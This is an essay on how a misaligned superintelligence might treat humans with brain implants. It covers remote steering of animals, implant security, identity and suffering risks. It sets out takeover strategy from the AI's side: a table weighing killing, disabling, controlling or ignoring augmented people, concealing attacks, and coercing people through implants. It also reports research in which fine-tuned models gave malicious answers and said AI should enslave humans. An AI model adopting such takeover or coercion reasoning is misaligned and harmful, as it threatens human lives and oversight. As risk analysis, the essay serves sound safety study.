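Scientists have been steering animals by stimulating their brains for more than twenty years. *Rat navigation guided by remote control* (Talwar, Xu and Hawley, 2002) described guiding a rat from a distance, much as one would guide an intelligent robot. The team put electrodes into the brains of five rats and fitted each with an electronic backpack, according to Science News' *Rescue Rat*. Stimulating the region that processes whisker signals made a rat feel a touch on its left or right side. When it turned towards the touch, the researchers rewarded it by stimulating the medial forebrain bundle, a pathway involved in pleasure.

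Rewards also encouraged the rats to keep moving. The researchers got them to climb a tree, cross rubble and enter a brightly lit arena that rats normally avoid. An operator with a laptop could steer them from up to 500 metres away, according to innovations report's *Here come the Ratbots*. After a week of training, the rats turned on cue without a reward.

Even continuous stimulation of the pleasure pathway couldn't make a rat jump from a dangerous height. "They're not zombies, they work with their instincts," Talwar said. Robin Murphy, who developed rescue robots, told Science News that it was unclear how an operator would guide a rat that was out of sight, or whether the rewards would keep a distracted rat on task.

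Researchers have since steered pigeons, carp, geckos, beetles and cockroaches, among other animals. In their review *Construction, Control, and Application of Cyborg Animal*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that the results vary a great deal. In one rat study, stimulating part of the thalamus, which relays sensations, produced the intended turn every time without any training. But an automatic system that guided rats towards a target succeeded in only 65% of attempts when there were obstacles. Stimulation made pigeons fly higher or lower about 90% of the time, while a method for making them turn in flight worked 50–66% of the time.

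Ma and colleagues note that the same stimulation can have different effects on two animals of one species, and even on one animal at different times. Control usually lasts only as long as a short burst of stimulation, and geckos stop moving as soon as the burst ends. Control also becomes less reliable over time, perhaps because the electrodes shift or the repeated stimulation affects the nerves. Electrical current also spreads to parts of the brain the researchers didn't intend to reach. *A Novel Method for the Locomotion Control of a Rat Robot* adds that rats gradually lose their trained responses after the experiments end.

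The technology has left the laboratory despite these problems. In November 2026 the Russian firm Neiry was offering surveillance pigeons with brain implants that direct where they fly, according to *Russian firm offers remotely guided 'biodrone' surveillance pigeons* (Jones, 2026). The system is still in a trial phase and available only in Russia.

A superintelligence could probably overcome some of these limits by learning how each brain responds and continuously adjusting the signals, but it couldn't stimulate a region its electrodes didn't reach. The commands in these experiments were also very simple, such as "turn left" and "stop". Getting a person to lie to a colleague or repair a power station against their will would be far harder.

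### Moving without meaning to

Some of the human evidence comes from patients who are awake during brain surgery. According to *From Freedom From to Freedom To*, stimulating brain areas that help prepare movements can create an urge to move, or produce movements that patients regard as their own. When surgeons stimulate the primary motor cortex instead, patients may feel that something outside them is imposing the movement.

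People may also fail to notice that stimulation has stopped them. Fornia, Puglisi and colleagues (2020), in *Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness*, studied 12 patients during surgery for brain tumours. The patients kept turning a handle with their right hand while the researchers briefly stimulated different parts of the brain. Eight had to say "OK" while the hand was working and "STOP" if something went wrong, and the other four answered a question afterwards.

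Stimulating either the premotor cortex, which helps plan movements, or an area that processes touch could bring the hand to a complete halt. Patients always noticed when the researchers stimulated the touch area. During premotor stimulation, patients said "OK" in eight of nine trials although their hand had stopped. The four patients who answered afterwards said they had carried out the movement in all four trials. The sample was small, and movement restarted once the stimulation ended. Still, the results suggest that people might not always know when certain implants were interfering with them.

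Moving another person's body doesn't require a device in that person's brain. In *Cortically Interfaced Human Avatar Enables Remote Volitional Grasp and Shared Discriminative Touch*, a paralysed participant used a brain implant to move other people's hands. A computer decoded the intended movement and sent signals to electrodes that stimulated the other participants' muscles. An AI could presumably send the same kind of signals to anyone wearing the electrodes, though the wearer could take them off.

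None of these experiments made a person carry out a plan they opposed. Most of today's implants for controlling a computer mainly record brain activity, so they would be poor tools for forcing someone to act. An AI that wanted human help could also pay people, deceive them or threaten their families without surgery. Control through an implant would be most useful to an AI that needed a particular person who couldn't be bribed or frightened.

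### Who could get into an implant?

Implants depend on software, and many communicate with computers outside the body, so they could have the same general weaknesses as other connected devices. Rafferty summarises earlier research on how criminals might exploit these weaknesses to steal passwords or private thoughts, blackmail users, or interfere with a device that someone relies on medically. An attacker might also be able to cause pain or affect movement through a deep brain stimulator, which is used to treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease.

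That research mostly concerns attacks on individuals by human criminals, who might find it easier to steal a phone than to attack one of these devices. A misaligned AI that had taken over the manufacturers' computers could perhaps reach every user of a device at once. Good security could make this harder, and a device that never connected to a network would be even harder to attack. But people want a merge so that they can exchange large amounts of information with powerful computers, which requires a connection.

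An attacker doesn't need to understand the brain to turn a device off. Someone who speaks through an implant could lose their voice, and someone whose heart depends on a pacemaker could die. Attackers will therefore probably be able to disable augmented people long before anyone can control their behaviour in detail.

### Kill, disconnect, control or ignore

None of these writers compares all the options a misaligned AI would have for dealing with augmented people, so the comparison below is an inference from their arguments.

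| Option | While the AI is still fighting for power | After it has won |
|---|---|---|
| Kill them | Ends the threat from those people, but might expose the AI and provoke others | Takes little effort and leaves no risk, but loses anything they were useful for |
| Disable their implants | Takes little effort if the AI controls the software, and might look like a fault; leaves ordinary opponents | Takes little effort; leaves about the same risk as ordinary survivors |
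| Control them | Could give it helpers in important places, but current methods are unreliable and others might notice | Requires supervision and has little value once robots can do the work |
| Ignore them | Takes no effort, but they might resist or help build a rival | Takes almost no effort; the risk is small if the AI can watch them |

How an AI still fighting for power would treat augmented people would depend on who they were. It could ignore a patient who used an implant to write emails. It might want to control an engineer at a company that made AI chips or, if that was too difficult, disable the engineer's implant. It would have the most reason to kill augmented people if they were about to stop it and it had no quieter way to prevent them. An AI confident of winning soon might do nothing, since any attack could give it away.

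Disabling the implant would often be better for the AI than killing the person, because it would remove the abilities that made an augmented human more dangerous than anyone else. It would work less well if the person kept those abilities, for example because they had already used the implant to learn how to build a superintelligence, or had added living tissue to their brain, as Kitamura proposes. An AI that was unsure whether it had disabled every device might also kill people it would otherwise have spared.

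After the AI had won, augmented people would have few ways to threaten it. Shulman suggests that it could assign several superintelligent guards to every human, including augmented ones, and their implants might make them easier to watch. Whether it killed them would then depend mainly on whether it had any reason to keep humans alive. An AI that spared ordinary people would have little reason to kill augmented ones if it could switch off their machine parts and leave them alive.

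### Are we jellyfish?

Some people think a misaligned AI would probably avoid or cooperate with humans even if it could destroy them. Many unequal relationships in nature work this way. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away, and the wolves catch rodents more easily near the monkeys. People swim away from jellyfish instead of trying to exterminate them, and mostly ignore plankton.

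Fighting also tends to get harder as it goes on, because the weaker side adapts and retaliates. Criminal gangs and large companies often divide up a market when destroying their rivals would take too much effort. More intelligence would help an AI destroy people, but it would also help the AI avoid them or find ways to work with them. On this view, greater intelligence alone is no reason to expect more violence.

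Peaceful relationships between species show that a stronger party doesn't always destroy a weaker one, but counting them doesn't tell us how likely peace would be between a superintelligence and humans. People might build another superintelligence that could replace the first, a kind of threat that jellyfish don't pose to us. Attacking people could also become easier than leaving them alone as the superintelligence grew more capable. A government that can't defeat a rebel group may leave it alone for decades, then attack once the government has better weapons.

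The comparison with jellyfish would fit augmented people only if they were weak. If they could do a lot of damage, they would be more like the rebels, and the AI might avoid them or bargain with them only until it could defeat them safely. They could try to win lasting protection in that time, but an AI that expected to become much stronger would have little reason to keep its promises once it did.

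Indifference has also been deadly for many animals. People who clear a rainforest usually have nothing against the species that live there. Avoidance works for jellyfish partly because we don't want to live in the ocean, but an AI that kept expanding might eventually want every place where humans could live.

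## If it cared about humans, would it keep augmented people as they are?

Some people hope that a superintelligence will keep humans because it values something they provide. Musk's company xAI, for example, wants to build an AI that cares above all about truth and curiosity, hoping it will value humans because they discover truths and inspire curiosity. Others expect an AI with a taste for beauty to keep humans because they make art. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that all these hopes make the same mistake, because humans may be one source of truth or art but are almost never the best one.

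### Hens and eggs

An AI that valued truth or beauty might still be bad for humans, however pleasant those words sound. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an AI that loved symmetry. It could get more symmetry by replacing humans than by keeping them, even though human bodies are roughly symmetrical and people make a great many car wheels. The atoms in a human body could make something much more symmetrical, and a factory designed for the purpose could make symmetrical objects more efficiently than a civilisation can.

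If the AI had such an odd idea of symmetry that humans satisfied it best, the people alive today still wouldn't be safe, because the AI could clone the most symmetrical person it found or engineer better ones. It would also have no reason to let its humans wander around. It could make more of them if it stored them close together and used fewer resources on each one.

Farmers already keep chickens but change them to be more productive. Hens have survived because nobody has found a more efficient way to make eggs, but farms that care mainly about the number of eggs keep them in very unpleasant conditions. Farmers have also replaced the chickens of a thousand years ago with breeds that lay faster, and some modern meat chickens grow breasts so large that they can't walk. Farm animals may not stay useful, either. Several start-ups are trying to make beef without cows, and Yudkowsky and Soares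 expect that there would be far fewer cows if they succeeded.

This comparison doesn't imply that humanity would die out. Chickens are among the most numerous birds on Earth because people want their eggs and meat. If an AI could get what it wanted only from humans, it might keep billions of them. It would be much less likely to keep the people now alive, or let them live as they chose.

The AI might use augmentation as people use breeding, to make humans better suited to its purposes. Suppose it wanted original melodies and could get them only from human brains. It might give composers implants that suppressed boredom, reduced their need for sleep and recorded each idea as it occurred. The composers might then survive because of their machine parts, but the AI would have chosen those parts to get melodies.

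People who already had implants when the AI took over would probably gain little from having them, since the AI could install better ones in almost anybody. The implants could even make them less valuable to the AI. If it valued human art because humans think differently from machines, it might prefer a composer who worked at a piano to one who did half the work on a built-in computer.

### Caring about the people themselves

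Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is strongest for an AI that wants as much as possible of one thing. An AI that wanted only as much music as humanity makes today could leave musicians alone. But it could get the same amount from a computer, so it would have no particular reason to protect them.

The argument is weaker if the AI values originals, as a museum does when it keeps a Rembrandt rather than replacing it with a better painting. An AI that cared in this way about the humans who created it would want to keep those particular humans, not clones of them. But museum conservators also remove later additions from paintings. Such an AI might similarly see an augmented person as a damaged original and want to take the machine parts out.

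Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI that cared about people's welfare for its own sake would be different. They point out that some people press farms to treat chickens better because they care about the chickens as well as the price of eggs. A father who wants his daughter to play the piano well doesn't exchange her for a better pianist, because a replacement's greater efficiency matters little to someone who cares in this way.

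Greenblatt and his critics disagree about how likely an AI is to care enough to spare people. But even an AI that cared that much might change the people it spared. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that it would, just as someone who loves nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children, or give an anaesthetic to animals that insect larvae are eating alive. An AI might also let humanity develop while steering us towards its own strange preferences, much as people who love pugs have bred them with faces so flat that many struggle to breathe.

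An AI that cared about what people want might still alter them. Sotala and Yampolskiy report the worry that a machine programmed to satisfy as many human preferences as possible might change people's brains to make their desires easy to satisfy. Changing an ordinary person's desires this way would require brain surgery or drugs, but a software update might be enough for someone with a sufficiently advanced two-way implant. An AI that wanted to edit people might therefore start with the augmented ones.

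An AI that cared about people would notice that they object to having their minds rewritten. This is a good reason to doubt that it would rewrite them by force, but a weaker reason to doubt that it would persuade them to change. The AI could offer one small improvement after another, each of which the person accepted, until they had become someone they would have refused to become if the AI had described the result at the start.

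### Would a half-machine person count as human?

An AI might also have learned to care about humans in general, and then it would matter whom it regarded as human. Nobody seems to have tested how an AI's concern for humans would extend to people who are partly machine, so both answers below are inferences from what writers have said about cyborgs and about the concepts AIs learn.

The case for "yes" starts with how AIs learn. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that training on a vast amount of human writing probably gives AIs many human-like concepts before developers shape their motives. Evolution couldn't make humans want to spread their genes as such, because until recently humans had no concept of genetic fitness. But an AI will already understand honesty and harmlessness when developers try to make it honest and harmless.

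If an AI learned the word "human" in the same way, it would learn from text that treats people with machine parts as people. News stories describe Arbaugh as a man with an implant, and writers treat a woman with a pacemaker as human. An AI that used the word as most writers do could easily include everyone who is augmented today.

But Carlsmith also thinks it quite plausible that the motives of AIs built with current methods are strange and will stay strange. He compares these AIs to programs that recognise cats in pictures, which work well enough to be useful but misjudge certain altered images that wouldn't fool a person. He finds this comparison fairly comforting for an AI meant to follow instructions safely, because it only needs to get enough cases right. He is much less comfortable about an AI that pursues its own long-term goals as far as possible, since small errors in those goals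 could ruin almost everything.

An AI's concept of a human might fail for half-machine people, because few of them appear in its training data and the people who write about them disagree. Kevin Warwick, an engineer, experimented on himself. In 1998 a doctor put a radio identification chip in his arm, and the chip opened doors and switched on lights for him. Surgeons later connected an array of 100 electrodes to a nerve in his arm. He used it to control a robotic hand in England from New York and to exchange simple signals with his wife's nervous system.

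Warwick (2016) argues in *Transhumanism* that hip replacements, pacemakers and cochlear implants repair a body, whereas linking a healthy brain to a computer to give it new abilities changes the nature of the individual. He calls the result a "transhuman" and contrasts it with people who "wish to remain human". An AI that took its idea of humanity from Warwick might not count the people who had augmented themselves most as human.

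Suppose a stroke damaged the part of a woman's brain that forms new memories, and surgeons replaced it with a chip. Ten years later she added a link to an AI that now does most of her planning and calculation. Her parents and friends are human and her brain is mostly biological, but machines do nine-tenths of the computing behind her decisions. What would an AI with some concern for humans do with her?

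If it cared about anyone who had wishes of their own, it would have as much reason to spare her as anybody else. If it cared about members of the human species, it might count only her living tissue as human and the rest as equipment. It could then keep her body safe but take the machines for other uses, and she would lose her ability to form memories and perhaps her memories of the last ten years. If it cared about people like those it had read about, it might regard her as a poor example and try to make her more typical. If it cared most about highly capable minds, it might prefer her to her neighbours, at least until it built something more capable.

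Ordinary language seems to favour counting an augmented person as human, since her family and doctors would call her one. Still, almost any concept of humanity will cover a person without implants, and some won't cover her. If the AI cares about humans as such, augmentation adds a risk that other people don't face, and it is hard to see what she would gain in return.

### Would the survivor be the same person?

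An AI could keep an augmented person's body alive while changing so much that the person was no longer there. *Could You Merge With AI?* (Turner and Schneider, 2020) raises a similar doubt about people who merge with AI voluntarily. It imagines a shop in 2045 that sells "Merge", a product that gradually moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. The paper argues that before buying it, customers should know which of their properties are essential, meaning properties they could not exist without. It says that knowingly giving up one of these would be "tantamount to suicide", even if the resulting being were highly intelligent.

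Philosophers disagree about which properties these are. The table lists the four theories that Turner and Schneider discuss and what each seems to imply about gradual replacement and about an AI that leaves the brain alive but rewires it.

| Theory | What you are | If chips gradually replaced your brain | If an AI rewired your living brain to give you a new personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-based materialism | Your brain and body | You would die at some point | You would probably survive |
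| Psychological theories | Your memories, beliefs and other mental features | You might survive, if the chips preserved them | You might not survive |
| Dualism | A soul or other immaterial mind | It depends on whether your soul stayed | It depends on whether your soul stayed |
| No-self view | Nothing that lasts | There was no self to lose | There was no self to lose |

Supporters of merging mostly prefer a psychological theory that treats a person as a pattern, like a computer program. Kurzweil compares himself to the pattern water makes as it flows past rocks in a stream. The water changes every moment, but the pattern can last for years. He says even neurons replace all their molecules within a month, and if people already survive that, he sees no reason why a change to silicon should kill them.

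Turner and Schneider object that a program is an abstract list of instructions, like an equation, whereas people exist at particular places and times and make things happen. This seems to overlook that a program running on a particular computer also has a location and makes things happen. Someone who thinks people are patterns could say that a person is the running program.

Copying creates a harder problem. Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), an excerpt from Schneider's book *Artificial You*, discusses a novel in which Jake Sullivan, who is dying of a tumour, pays a company to scan his brain and transfer him into an android. He expects to wake up in the new body, but instead hears the doctor say the scan is over. The android has his memories and believes it is Jake, but he is still in the scanner with his tumour. Having Jake's pattern can't be enough to be Jake, because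 two beings now have it and they are plainly not one person.

Schneider considers also requiring that a person follow a continuous path through space and time. The man in the scanner does this but the android doesn't, so the requirement would rule out surviving as an upload. Gradual replacement could still meet the condition. Suppose a tiny device learned how one neuron behaved and then took its place, and other devices did the same until no original neurons were left. The person would stay in one body throughout, behaving as usual, and no single replacement would seem important enough to kill them.

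The whole process could be harmful even if each replacement seems harmless. Taking one grain of sand from a heap never seems to destroy it, yet eventually there is no heap. In an interview with Horgan in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, Schneider says that if the self depends on a working brain, someone who replaces too much of their brain will "at some point" kill themselves, which she calls "brain drain". No one can say where that point is.

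Schneider also separates whether a person survives from whether anyone is conscious afterwards. A replaced brain might be conscious but belong to a new person, or it might not be conscious if silicon cannot support consciousness. She proposes a "chip test", in which doctors replace a damaged part of the brain involved in consciousness with a chip and ask the patient what has changed. If the patient reported losing part of their experience, that would be good evidence that the chip does not support consciousness. A report of no change would be weaker evidence that it does, because a chip that copied the tissue's effects on speech would produce the same report whether or not it supported consciousness.

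Turner and Schneider doubt that any such test could settle questions of identity, since an upload and a perfect duplicate would both sincerely claim to be the original. They recommend "metaphysical humility" and want regulators to make companies tell customers about the dispute, much as some hospitals require counselling before a genetic test. Schneider would prefer slow biological enhancements, but she told Horgan that if a brain tumour were about to kill her, she might try some chips and hope that brain drain didn't happen. Someone who expected an AI to kill them anyway could reason the same way, if they had reason to think the chips would make the AI spare them.

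These doubts apply much more to replacing brain tissue than to adding electrodes. Neuralink's patients keep the brains, memories and personalities they had before, so under any of the four theories they have little reason to worry that they have become someone else. Whether augmentation helps other people is a separate question. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that uploads who defended humanity against AI would be useful even if they were different people from the originals, or weren't conscious.

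### Cyborg values and empty modules

Connecting a person to a machine could also change what they value. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that connecting a brain to programs very unlike it could substantially alter how the brain works. Even small differences might lead people to adopt what Warwick calls "cyborg values". In *Cyborg morals, cyborg values, cyborg ethics*, Warwick (2003) warned that cyborgs might act against humanity's interests. He later asked whether they would come to see ordinary humans as we see cows or chimpanzees, and whether it was morally acceptable for them to give up their individuality and become nodes in a machine network.

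None of this has happened to anyone yet. Warwick's experiments connected computers to a nerve in his arm, so we can learn little from them about how a link to the brain would affect a person's morals. Education, religion and having children also change people's values, and we rarely say that the earlier person has died. But those influences don't usually have a single designer. If a misaligned AI ran the machine half of somebody's mind, it could choose how their values changed.

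Something similar might happen to the story a person tells about their own life. The narrative view, a psychological theory of identity, holds that this story is part of what makes someone the same person over time. Turner and Schneider discuss cameras worn around the neck that take pictures all day, which software can then arrange into a story. They are unsure whether letting a device do this would strengthen or weaken a person's identity. An AI that wrote the story for its own purposes would be a more serious threat, since the person might sincerely remember having always shared its goals.

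Bostrom has a bleaker worry, which Sotala and Yampolskiy also describe. People might hand over their skills one at a time to external modules that have no experiences, perhaps starting with arithmetic and navigation, then moving on to planning and conversation. The modules would be better at the work, so people who used them would outcompete those who didn't. Eventually the modules would do everything, and there might be nobody left who experiences anything.

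This conclusion doesn't follow immediately for people whose brains still work. Using a calculator doesn't stop anyone from seeing or feeling pain, and someone who had handed over every decision could still be conscious. The worry applies better to uploads, who could delete whatever they no longer used. A misaligned AI could bring augmented people closer to that position by shutting down brain tissue that no longer contributed anything. If its concern for humans depended on how they behaved, it might not notice the loss, because the modules that replaced the person would still produce the same speech and laughter.

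### When a change counts as death

In his notes for Redwood Research estimating how many people a takeover would kill, Greenblatt counts a person as dead if an AI modifies them without their informed consent in a way that they would consider as bad as death, or that makes them an extremely different person. For example, the AI might give people wildly different preferences or rewire everyone's brain to approve of it. He also counts uploading people without their consent as death, unless they would be fine with it on reflection. He counts people who choose to be uploaded as alive, and he wouldn't call it extinction if humans made an informed decision to turn themselves into something very inhuman.

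Without this rule, an AI could reduce Greenblatt's death toll to almost nothing by turning everyone into contented admirers. Most people would regard that as losing humanity, even if everyone's body stayed alive. The rule also makes it possible to count survivors without first settling what a person is.

Greenblatt's rule fits none of the four theories, however. If two people underwent the same rewiring and ended up with the same kind of brain, but only one had agreed to it, Greenblatt would count that person as alive and the other as dead. A brain-based materialist would say that both survived. Someone who thought that a person was their memories and personality might say that neither did. The rule makes more sense as a judgement about which outcomes wrong people as badly as killing them.

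The definition of survival can affect the number of survivors more than anything the AI does. Suppose that, after a takeover, 1,000 augmented people still have living brains. The AI has left 200 of them alone. Another 300 made an informed choice to let it change them, and now have little in common with their earlier selves. It rewired the other 500 without asking, making them very different people who adore it. A doctor checking for brain activity would count all 1,000 as survivors, and so would a materialist who ties identity to the brain. Greenblatt would count 500, made up of those left alone and those who chose to change. A strict psychological theory might count only the 200 left alone.

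Consent is also hard to establish when one party can rewrite the other's mind. Approval afterwards is worthless as evidence if the AI created it, so the person would have to agree beforehand, knowing what they would become and free from manipulation. A patient who agrees to an implant for controlling a cursor hasn't agreed to whatever a later AI might do through it. If the AI used the implant to give the patient a new set of desires, the patient would count as dead under Greenblatt's rule, even if the implant worked perfectly and the patient reported being happier than ever.

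## How could the lives of the survivors be made bad?

An AI could leave a person's memories and character alone and still give them a terrible life. Most research on this possibility concerns far more victims than the people now alive. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as a risk of severe suffering "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". They have space settlement in mind, and cite an estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) warns that either humans or a misaligned AI could cause suffering on this scale by colonising space.

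Sotala and Gloor describe three kinds of outcome. In an astronomical suffering outcome, part of the population suffers so much that its suffering outweighs all the suffering in Earth's history. In a net suffering outcome, more people at some point in time have lives filled mostly with suffering than with happiness. In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, this is true when counting everyone who will ever live.

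Suppose an AI kept 1,000 people, made 600 of them miserable and the rest happy, and no other minds existed. That would be a net suffering outcome, but far from an astronomical one unless the AI kept those people alive for an immense time or copied their minds. If a star supported 10^25 minds, and one in a billion were in agony while the rest were happy, there would be 10^16 victims. An AI could also fill the galaxy with suffering machines after killing every human, so we need separate arguments about how human survivors would fare.

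### Use without regard for welfare

People could suffer as a side effect if the AI wanted something from them and gave their welfare no weight. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* calls this "incidental" suffering and compares it to slavery. Slaveholders wanted labour. Apart from punishments, they mostly didn't aim to cause pain, but they allowed a great deal of it because they gave their victims so little moral consideration.

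An AI might also want people to experiment on. Bostrom worries that an AI could run simulations of humans detailed enough to be conscious, study them and then delete them, which he calls "mind crime". Until its simulations were good enough, it might study living people instead. Someone whose implant already recorded their brain activity would presumably be a convenient subject.

The AI could use pain to manage its workers. Sotala and Gloor point out that pain evolved because it guides behaviour, and that it may be the simplest way to do so. An AI might therefore build artificial workers that feel pain. They call these workers "suffering subroutines". They also draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's theory that negative emotions trigger specific responses, such as running away, while joy encourages play, which builds skills and friendships. An AI that supplied its workers with everything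 they needed, and didn't want them to become independent, might have a use for fear but very little for joy. Sotala and Gloor are discussing machines, but an AI that could adjust a human worker's emotions might make the same choice.

A superintelligence might also hurt people to make them obey. *AI Doomers Should Raise Hell*, a forum post urging campaigners to talk more about suffering, gives the example of Hernán Cortés, who used torture to break local resistance while racing rival Spaniards to conquer the Aztecs. AIs competing with each other might do the same while they still needed human labour. But torture provokes resistance, so paying or deceiving workers might get more work out of them.

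### Caring that goes wrong

An AI that cared about something close to human welfare could be more dangerous to survivors than one that didn't care at all. Sotala and Gloor use the term "flawed realization" for cases where an AI has most human values right but a single flaw ruins the result. In Victorian London, for example, some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they feared it would cause "lascivious" dreams. An AI that gave too much weight to propriety might let people suffer to protect it. An AI trained on modern writing would at least find far more support for pain relief than opposition to it.

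A simpler mistake would be to build an AI that cares only about keeping people alive. *AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* argues that this is a much easier goal to give an AI than human flourishing, and that an AI could achieve it while making people's lives unbearable. Such an AI would have a strong reason to augment people, replacing each organ with a machine as it failed, whether or not they wanted to go on living.

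A programming error might even make an AI pursue the opposite of what people value. Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering, so most failures wouldn't produce an AI that aimed to cause it. But DiGiovanni notes that an AI trained to reduce suffering has to represent suffering, and a small error could then make the AI try to increase it. OpenAI had a harmless case of such a reversal in 2019, when a bug trained a language model to produce the kind of text that people rated worst.

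In the online discussion *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, one commenter puts the chance of such a catastrophe near zero, because developers would have to get everything else about the AI almost perfect. Another cites OpenAI's bug as a counterexample. The bug shows such errors can happen, but it produced text so obviously bad that nobody could have mistaken the model for a success. An error would be much harder to correct if it appeared only after the AI had taken over.

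The AI might also become malicious through training. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* describes efforts to understand how sadism, spite and an excessive wish to punish might emerge in AI systems. The Center, a nonprofit that works on preventing s-risks, would rather a misaligned AI be indifferent to people than malicious. Taylor, in *Measurement Research Agenda*, defines spite as a preference for frustrating what others want, and vengefulness as spite towards those the AI believes have wronged it. Augmented people who had fought a vengeful AI would be obvious targets.

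Some evidence suggests that training can produce hostile behaviour nobody asked for. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* includes an experiment, published in *Nature*, in which Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code. The models then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. In some cases, up to half of their answers were misaligned. Another experiment trained GPT-4.1 only to express unpopular tastes in areas such as music and architecture, and about 16% of its answers to similar test questions were then misaligned. These models behaved inconsistently, and a chatbot that talks about enslaving people might not try to do it. But the results make it harder to assume that a misaligned AI would be indifferent.

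### People as hostages

An AI with no interest in human pain might still hurt people to extort something from somebody who cared about them. That party would have to be powerful enough to have something the AI wants, and willing to give it up to protect people. It might be an AI that humans had aligned, or an alien civilisation. Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, considers such threats an unlikely motive for harming humans, but thinks that if they occurred they would probably lead to outcomes worse than death.

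*AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* argues that aligning just one AI could make things worse, because it would give all the others a reason to torture people. This seems too strong, since an aligned AI could also defend people, and it might refuse to give in to threats so that nobody would gain by making them. DiGiovanni points out that carrying out a threat leaves both sides worse off, so they have an incentive to reach a deal first. But human wars also leave both sides worse off, and they still happen when each side misjudges what the other will do. Taylor's list of dangerous traits includes a tendency to make large threats and to escalate conflicts.

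Living people might make better hostages than uploads. Whoever the AI was threatening could doubt whether a simulated person felt anything, but would have little doubt about someone with a working human brain. If that person had an implant that recorded brain activity, the AI could send the recording as proof. So although uploads take fewer resources to keep, an AI that wanted hostages might prefer augmented humans.

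### What machine parts add

A captor's power over an ordinary person is limited because captives lose consciousness, can refuse to eat or cooperate, and eventually die. Machine parts could weaken all these protections.

Sotala and Gloor imagine a cruel society keeping criminals alive indefinitely to torture them, or healing every injury its captives suffered so that the abuse could continue. An AI could do this more easily to people with replaceable organs than to people whose bodies were wearing out. If a machine supplied someone's nutrients, they couldn't go on hunger strike. If an implant could also interrupt their movements, as researchers have briefly done during brain surgery, they might not be able to resist physically or unplug the device.

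The AI could also change what captives feel and want, which prisons and drugs can do only crudely. A captive who hated the work might stop hating it, or might still hate it but feel an overwhelming urge to continue. Either way, the captive would no longer refuse to work.

People without implants would be safer only for as long as the AI didn't think them worth an operation.

### Stimulation that changes mood and desire

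Doctors can already change some people's moods with deep brain stimulation, which sends electrical pulses through implanted electrodes. In 1999, a team in Paris described a 65-year-old woman who was receiving it for Parkinson's disease and had no history of depression. When the doctors stimulated a point just below the one that relieved her symptoms, she became deeply sad within seconds, began to cry and said she no longer wanted to live. The feeling disappeared less than 90 seconds after they turned off the current.

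Improving mood has been harder. In 2005, researchers reported that stimulation near the subgenual cingulate, a region involved in sadness, had produced lasting remission in four of six patients with severe depression. In a later trial, doctors implanted electrodes in 90 patients but left the current off in 30 for the first six months. About 20% of those receiving stimulation improved substantially, compared with 17% of those whose devices were off.

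Better results may depend on adapting the treatment to each brain. In 2021, a team at the University of California, San Francisco described one woman whose implant detected a pattern of brain activity linked to her depression and responded with six seconds of stimulation, up to 300 times a day. Her depression went into remission within months. One case can't establish how often this would work, but it shows that software can monitor a person's mood and try to correct it without anyone making a decision each time.

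Stimulation can affect cravings too. In a Chinese pilot study of eight people addicted to heroin, five stayed off the drug for more than three years after surgeons implanted electrodes in the brain's reward system and a nearby bundle of nerve fibres. The study had no comparison group, so some might have recovered anyway.

Brain stimulation can create a craving. In 1986, doctors described a woman with an electrode in her thalamus that was meant to treat chronic pain but also gave her pleasure. She could adjust the current herself, and at her worst she did so all day, neglecting her family and developing a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. At times she begged relatives to limit her access to the device, then demanded it back. An AI that controlled such an electrode could give someone a powerful reason to obey without making them happy.

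Brain stimulation can even change a person's tastes. A Dutch man receiving it for obsessive-compulsive disorder developed a passion for Johnny Cash's music, but lost that passion whenever the stimulator's batteries ran down.

Another Dutch patient, a 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease, became manic when his stimulator was on and was bedridden when it was off. His doctors turned it off, judged him competent to decide, and asked what he wanted. He chose to live in a psychiatric hospital with the stimulator on. His doctors could ask him only because they were willing to turn off the device that was affecting his judgement, which a misaligned AI might never do.

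Doctors tend to publish single cases like these because they are striking, and most patients don't react this way. The effects also depend on exactly where the electrodes are. An AI couldn't set someone's mood through an implant that only records, so among augmented people alive today, those with deep brain stimulators would be more exposed. More than 100,000 people have received one, mostly for movement disorders.

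Making someone miserable may also be easier than making them well. Sotala and Gloor cite the "Anna Karenina principle", which holds that many things have to go right for success but one failure can ruin it. If this applies to mood, the weak results of the depression trial are poor evidence of how hard it would be to cause despair.

### Contentment as a harm

An AI could use the same methods to make its survivors happy. In 2012, researchers described a German patient whose happiness rose with the voltage of his brain stimulator until it became overwhelming. He accepted a lower setting, but the next day he asked his doctor to turn it up so he would feel a little happier at home. The doctor refused. An AI that wanted people to be content might have raised the setting even if he hadn't asked.

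The AI could harm survivors without making them suffer, by holding their mood at a constant high. They might feel no pain, and their lives would count as happy by the definitions that Sotala and Gloor use. But they would have lost the ability to respond emotionally to what was happening to them. They might learn that their children had died, or that the AI had taken over the world, and feel as cheerful as before.

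Treatment for depression usually aims to restore a patient's normal range of feeling, so that they can enjoy good news and still grieve for a friend. Whether brain stimulation harms someone therefore depends less on how happy it makes them than on whether their feelings still respond to events and whether they chose it when they could have refused.

A distorted form of caring could easily make survivors' lives bad, because adjusting a person's mood might take much less effort than giving them a good life. One reader of Greenblatt's notes expected that, 99% of the time, an AI that took over with some leftover concern for humans would simulate crude versions of people praising it around the clock, though the reader admitted making up the figure. An AI could do something similar to living people with implants.

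An AI whose goal was to be praised might change only what people said, not how they felt. Someone could then tell visitors "I'm happy" while in agony. No existing implant can do this, but an AI with enough control over people's speech and movement could get the praise without removing their pain.

### How likely is any of this?
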